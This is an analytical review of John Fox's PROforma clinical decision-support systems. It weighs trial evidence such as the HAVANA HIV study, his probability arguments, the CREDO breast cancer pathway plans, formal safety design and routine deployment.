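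Two other tools had smaller roles. CADMIUM detects tiny calcium deposits on mammograms and uses their pattern to assess whether they are likely to be harmless. Fox and colleagues report that specially trained radiographers missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms when they used it. Since CADMIUM also processed the images, some of the improvement may have come from finding the deposits rather than reasoning about them. REACT helps to plan care for people with a high inherited risk. Seven of eight clinical geneticists doubted its value at first, but seven of the eight strongly supported it after trying it in a consultation with an actor. This is encouraging, but it is only the opinion of eight people and does not show that the care plans were better.

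### Retrogram and the HAVANA trial

HIV mutates quickly, and some mutations make it resistant to drugs. When a patient's treatment stops controlling the virus, a laboratory can test the virus's genes for these mutations (genotyping). The doctor must then judge which drugs are still likely to work. Retrogram interprets the test results and advises on treatment.

*Clinical utility of HIV-1 genotyping and expert advice* (2002) reports the HAVANA trial, which randomised 326 patients whose treatment was failing to genotyping or no genotyping, and also to expert advice or no expert advice. Retrogram interpreted the genotyping results. The expert advice came from a committee, which recommended a new treatment based on the clinical information and, for genotyped patients, the test result. *Expert Advice Matters When Interpreting Resistance Testing*, Levin's report of early results presented at a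 conference, describes the committee as virologists and clinicians, so the randomised advice came from people rather than software.

After 24 weeks, 48.5% of the patients with genotyping had fewer than 400 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood, against 36.2% of those without, or about one more patient for every eight tested. Doctors and patients knew who had been tested, which might have affected how carefully patients took their tablets, but viral load is measured in a laboratory, so their expectations are unlikely to have biased the measurement itself. The committee's advice also helped patients whose second line of treatment had failed, with an odds ratio of 3.2, though the confidence interval was wide (1.2 to 8.3).

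Fox and colleagues call HAVANA "the most definitive trial of a PROforma application to date". They say that genotyping improved the results, and that many more patients reached the target when Retrogram interpreted the test and supported the decision. The trial does not support the second claim, because it had no group with genotyping but without Retrogram and so could not measure what the software added. Some of the genotyped patients also had input from the committee, and Fox's group seems to have credited the software with the committee's contribution.

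Levin's early figures, from 274 patients, roughly show how the four groups did. He reports results for patients who had both kinds of help, results for those who had neither, and averages with and without each kind. The two approximate figures below follow from those averages if the groups were equal in size.

| Patients below 400 copies at 24 weeks | Without the committee | With the committee |
|---|---|---|
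| No genotyping | 36% | about 48% |
| Genotyping, interpreted by Retrogram | about 45% | 69% |

Doctors who had the test and Retrogram but no committee did about nine points better than doctors who had neither. Doctors who had the committee but not the test did about as well. Combining the test with the committee gave by far the best results, which suggests that the software could not replace the specialists. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the success rates in the final report were lower.

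Retrogram may well have contributed to the benefit of genotyping, because doctors without the right expertise can struggle to interpret the test, as Levin notes. A trial to measure its contribution would have to give every patient the test and randomise their doctors to receive either Retrogram's interpretation or an ordinary laboratory report.

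## What did Fox conclude about deploying medical AI, and does the evidence support him?

Fox concluded that trials had already shown the value of PROforma tools, and that the next steps were to support a patient's whole course of care and to design safety in from the start. The evidence supports the first point for decisions about simulated cases. His plans for whole courses of care went largely untested, as did most of his advice on safety.

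### Eight positive studies

In 2006 Fox and colleagues counted eight quantitative studies of PROforma applications, all with significant positive results. They argued that if each study had been equally likely to succeed or fail, the probability of eight successes would be 0.5 to the eighth power, or 0.0039.

An even chance is a fair assumption for testing whether the tools have no effect, but that idea is easy to reject because CAPSULE and TADS matched the answer keys, so their advice could hardly lower a clinician's score. A harder test is to compare PROforma with other decision-support systems. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials. Clinicians performed better with the software in 62 of the 97 trials that measured their performance, or 64%. If eight systems each had a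 64% chance of success, all eight would succeed about 3% of the time, seven times as often as Fox's figure implies.

The calculation also treats the eight studies as independent. They involved different clinicians and medical problems, but several tools came from the same laboratory, which often tested them with the same crossover design on simulated cases. If that design favours the tool, all the studies that used the design are biased in the same direction.

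It isn't clear which eight studies Fox and colleagues meant. They describe results for only seven systems, so they may have counted one twice. Two of the seven are weak evidence, because the REACT result was the opinion of eight geneticists and HAVANA could not measure what Retrogram added. Without those two, five successes remain and the probability rises to 0.03.

Even one or two unpublished failures would weaken the argument. With one, the probability of doing at least as well by chance (eight or more successes out of nine) is 0.02. With two, the probability (eight or more out of ten) is 0.055, above the usual threshold for significance. There is no sign that Fox's group hid a failure, though the 2006 paper gives no result for the cancer referral tool.

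Fox's count of successful trials kept growing. He wrote in *The CREDO stack*, a paper from about 2014, that all trials to date had shown measurable benefits. In a later paper with the same short title, he put the number of successful trials at 16 (Fox, 2020). Wyatt gives the same number in his obituary of Fox and adds that only some of the studies were randomised. Neither of them gives the number of trials that found no benefit.

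Fox also wrote in 2020 that the 16 trials showed performance "superior to that of clinicians". But the trials of CAPSULE, RAGs, LISA and TADS showed that clinicians did better with the software than without it; they did not compare the software alone with clinicians.

### Who ran the trials

Garg and colleagues found that 74% of trials succeeded when the software's developers were also study authors, and only 28% when they were not. Fox's trials of prescribing, inherited risk and breast assessment all belong to the first group. Eight successes in a row are unremarkable, because they would happen about 9% of the time even if PROforma tools were only as good as other systems tested by their own developers.

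The reason for the gap matters more than its size. Garg and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic developers may motivate the users, build software that fits the clinic better, and provide more training and technical help. Developers may also assess the outcomes with some bias, or publish mainly their successes. Better motivation, software and support would produce a real benefit that another hospital might not get, whereas biased assessment or selective publication would make the reported benefit larger than the real one. Fox's group had less room for biased marking than many developers, because an expert panel or a treatment protocol usually determined the right answers. Garg and colleagues also warn that their estimate is imprecise and that the link may not be causal.

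In the same review, only seven of the 52 trials that measured a patient outcome found an improvement, though most of the 52 were too small to detect one. Garg and colleagues nevertheless thought it reasonable to accept better performance by clinicians as initial proof, especially where it meets accepted standards of care, and to check the effect on patients later. That is a fair defence of Fox's early trials, but a weaker one of the later programme, which still relied mainly on evidence about clinicians' performance two decades after CAPSULE.

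### The sum of 65 decisions

To argue for going beyond single decisions, Fox started with breast cancer care. His group mapped a woman's care from her first symptoms to follow-up and found about 65 points where a wrong decision could harm her or make treatment less effective. The triple assessment that TADS supports includes only four of them.

If every decision has the same chance of error and the errors are independent, the proportion of patients who experience no error is (1 − error rate) raised to the power of the number of decisions. For 65 decisions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.99^65, or 52%, and an error rate of 5% gives 3.6%. Fox and colleagues report these as 50% and 3%.

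| Error rate per decision | No error in 4 decisions | No error in 20 | No error in 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 52% |
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 4% |

This is a good argument against supporting one decision at a time. A perfect tool for a single decision would leave 64 others unsupported, and at an error rate of 1% per decision, the proportion of women with faultless care would rise only from 52.0% to 52.6%.

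The assumptions make the problem look worse than it probably is. Few women face all 65 decisions, since many go home from the first clinic with nothing seriously wrong. Errors also tend to cluster, because some patients are harder to treat and one mistake can cause the next. At the extreme, if the same 1% of patients suffered every error, the other 99% would receive error-free care. With a 1% error rate, the true share of patients who receive error-free care would lie somewhere between 52% and 99%. Not every error does harm, since a colleague may notice it in time.

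On the other hand, real error rates may be higher than 5%, as Fox and colleagues suspected. In the TADS trial, clinicians without advice made a potentially critical error for 16 of 120 simulated patients, or about 3.5% for each of the four decisions. At that rate, only 10% of women would get through 65 decisions without a critical error. With advice, clinicians made such an error for one patient in 120, or 0.2% per decision, and 87% of women would get through. These figures are too dramatic to take literally, because the TADS cases were more varied than ordinary ones and the other 61 decisions may be easier. But they help explain why Fox thought that supporting a whole pathway was worth the effort.

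### What CREDO planned and delivered

CREDO was meant to test this idea. In 2006 Fox and colleagues planned to try out a full set of computer services for breast cancer, covering diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and communication within the team. They wanted to know how safe typical decisions were, where in the pathway software would help most, whether clinicians would value it and be freed from paperwork, and whether it would improve patients' experience.

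The design had more than 220 services. Each clinic would have its own software agent, a program that makes decisions within its specialty and passes information or responsibility to the others. Elizabeth Black, a member of the group, had already simulated a small network of this kind, with three family doctors, two family history clinics and a genetics clinic. When the simulated doctors referred patients in order of arrival, the average patient waited about 380 cycles of the program. When they also booked a provisional place at the genetics clinic, the average wait fell to 247 or 284 cycles, depending on the version. Reassigning those places by risk raised the average to 330, although a longer average may be acceptable if the highest-risk patients are seen sooner. The simulation showed that the agents could work together and was useful for comparing queues, but it involved no real clinics.

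By about 2014 Fox was using the name CREDO for his research programme, from psychology experiments to commercial software. The parts he reports as tested are separate tools. For example, he says the system for breast cancer team meetings followed best practice significantly more often than the team did alone. Neither of his papers on the CREDO stack reports a trial of the full pathway or an answer to the question about patients' experience. The sum of 65 decisions is therefore still only a reason to run an experiment. The largest part his group tested in a controlled trial was the four-decision clinic.

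### Formal design and its limits

Fox thought that medical software needed more than trials to make it safe. His book with Subrata Das, *Safe and Sound* (2000), proposed building such software on mathematical logic. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), a summary he sent to a mailing list, Fox wrote that design tools with a strong formal foundation could offer "some guarantees of quality and integrity".

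Such a guarantee might cover gaps in a guideline's rules. Suppose a guideline has one rule for patients under 50 and another for patients over 50, but none for patients who are exactly 50. A program that checks the rules as logic can find this gap at once, while a trial with a few dozen cases may never include a patient of that age. The check cannot show whether 50 is the right age for the treatment to change.

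Fox and Thomson (2003) acknowledge in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that nobody can prove a body of medical knowledge complete or correct, and that well-made software working as intended can still give bad advice, for instance to a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. In 2010 Fox and colleagues presented formal design as a foundation for learning from practice, not as a replacement for it, and conceded that "there is nothing as disastrous as a bad theory".

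Garg and colleagues provide some support for this position, although they were writing about trials. They point out that repeating a trial every time medical knowledge changes would be unrealistic. Something else has to protect patients between trials, and automatic checks are an obvious candidate.

No trial of Fox's tools tested whether formal design made them better. Fox and colleagues credit formal design with much of PROforma's success, but they say that other methods might bring equal or greater benefits. To find out, two teams would have to build the same guideline, one in PROforma and one in ordinary code, and compare the number of dangerous faults in the two versions.

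Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), in *Decision tools in health care*, argue that developers often build impressive technology without checking that clinicians need it, and that the field cares too much about differences between methods of reasoning, which matter little clinically. They would test a computer tool against a paper one and choose whichever solved the problem at the lower cost. The paper comparison in the RAGs study was too weak to show how well a good paper tool would have done.

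### Safety rules, reasons and review

Fox and Thomson wanted developers to match their precautions to the danger. Their highest risk level covers software whose advice could cause serious harm, such as by recommending a drug the patient must not take. The lowest covers software whose misuse would have no identifiable effect on health. Developers would keep a separate safety plan for anything above the lowest level. Where the risk to patients was significant, they would also write a "safety case" that lists each hazard and explains how the design deals with it. Fox and Thomson took legal advice and concluded that courts would almost certainly hold suppliers to a duty of care, whatever disclaimers they printed.

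Some safety rules could also run inside the software. Peter Hammond, who worked with Fox, reviewed more than 50 cancer treatment protocols and turned their precautions into general rules. For example, if drug A slows the body's removal of drug B, giving A first lets B build up to a dangerous level, so one rule schedules B first. Fox and Thomson also suggested "guardian" functions that monitor how clinicians use the system and intervene if a decision looks wrong. These ideas are sensible, but none of the trials compared a tool with and without them. LISA's perfect score came from its dosing advice and cannot be credited to a guardian.

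Fox's belief in the value of readable reasons was tested in CAPSULE, where explanations added no measured benefit to a list of recommended drugs. In 2010, Fox and colleagues cited other evidence, including a finding that 96% of family doctors preferred RAGs' report of reasons to a statistical display. That is a good argument for the screen design, but people can prefer a report without making better decisions from it.

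He also wanted doctors to review the medical knowledge in these systems as they review research papers. OpenClinical, the not-for-profit platform he founded, publishes small guideline programs called publets, more than 50 by Wyatt's count, so that other clinicians can criticise and revise them. Fox and Thomson recommend that reviewers both read the rules and run the program on standard cases, which should catch different kinds of mistake. No trial has compared reviewed publets with unreviewed ones. Reviewers would also have to recheck programs as medical knowledge changes. For example, Pathfinder, the group's COVID-19 tool, represented best practice as doctors understood it in March and April 2020.

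Finally, Fox wanted clinicians to stay in charge. He notes that Pathfinder could commit to a decision by itself, but it only makes recommendations for a person to approve. All the trials of his tools worked this way, so they cannot show whether this is safer than letting the software decide. They also cannot show whether clinicians would catch bad advice, because the tools' advice almost always matched the answer key. A proper test would include some wrong recommendations, which the family doctors who rarely questioned RAGs might not catch.

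Coiera, who had trained with Fox, makes a broader criticism with Westbrook and Wyatt in *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems* (2006). They argue that evaluating the software alone cannot establish whether it works, because that also depends on how clinicians use it when they are busy or poorly resourced. The filmed RAGs consultations, in which the result came up before the doctor was ready, support this argument.

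### Limited success in routine use

The 2010 commentary replied to Sittig and colleagues, who had listed ten "grand challenges" for decision support. Fox and colleagues quote Sittig and colleagues' conclusion that few systems in routine use had substantially improved care, despite successes at particular sites. They call this too pessimistic and point to their own successful trials. Those trials do not answer the criticism, because it concerned routine use and most of Fox's results came from simulated cases.

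A table in the same commentary is also awkward for Fox. It groups the trials in Garg and colleagues' review by the kind of help the software gave.

| Kind of support | Trials | Showed benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and reminders | 41 | 30 (73%) |
| Calculators and statistical models | 35 | 24 (69%) |
| Finding and filtering information | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Setting out options and choosing between them | 7 | 2 (29%) |
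| Complex care involving several disciplines | 0 | 0 |

Most PROforma tools belong in the fourth row, which has the lowest success rate, and CREDO was meant for the fifth, which is empty. Fox and colleagues call the successes "significant clinical benefits", but their total, 62, is the number of trials in which Garg and colleagues found that clinicians performed better. Improvements in patients' health were much rarer.

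Fox and colleagues reply that the field is still learning and that simple tools are easier to build. This is reasonable, and seven trials are too few to condemn a method, since two more successes would have taken the success rate above half. Their reply gives a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that the harder systems will work. Simple reminders had the better record when the commentary appeared, and a health service with a limited budget could sensibly have started with them.

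A large British trial shows how a guideline system can fail even when its medical content is sound. Eccles, McColl and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines on management of asthma and angina*, tested software in 60 general practices in north-east England. It had no significant effect on consultations, prescribing or any outcome that patients reported, probably because doctors and nurses seldom used it. Eccles and colleagues add that even with better technology, it would still be difficult to fit the software into consultations with patients who have several illnesses.

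Simulated trials hide this problem because researchers make sure everyone has the tool open. Suppose a tool raises correct decisions from 50% to 100% whenever a doctor uses it, but doctors use it in only one consultation out of 20. The overall rate rises only to 52.5%. Making the advice more accurate would not help, but prompting the doctor automatically might. Garg and colleagues found that systems succeeded in 73% of trials when they prompted users automatically, compared with 47% when users had to start the system themselves.

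Some PROforma systems did reach routine use. Fox lists a national programme for family doctors in New Zealand, an NHS symptom checker and a COVID-19 assessment tool in the emergency department of a Liverpool hospital. These deployments show that organisations were willing to pay for the technology and run it at scale, but not that patients fared better. For the symptom checker, Fox cites a case study on the website of InferMed, which sold the software, and for the Liverpool tool he cites the news page of his own company, Deontics.

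### Free text and current AI tools

One of Fox's technical judgements has not lasted. In 2010 he and his colleagues called the accurate extraction of information from free text "currently intractable", and expected coded records and artificial languages to be a safer basis for decision support. Language models have since made it practical for a doctor to describe a case in ordinary words. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) reviews a tool that accepts clinical questions and details of a patient's case, and answers with references to research. Its makers say it can take in new studies quickly, which is hard to do with a hand-written PROforma guideline.

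The references partly meet Fox's demand for advice that a doctor can check. Unlike a PROforma argument, though, they don't include the fact about the patient that makes them apply. A doctor who follows a reference to a study of younger, healthier people still has to notice that the patient is 80 and has kidney disease. Many doctors never opened CAPSULE's explanations, so a developer cannot assume that doctors will read a linked paper before acting on the answer.
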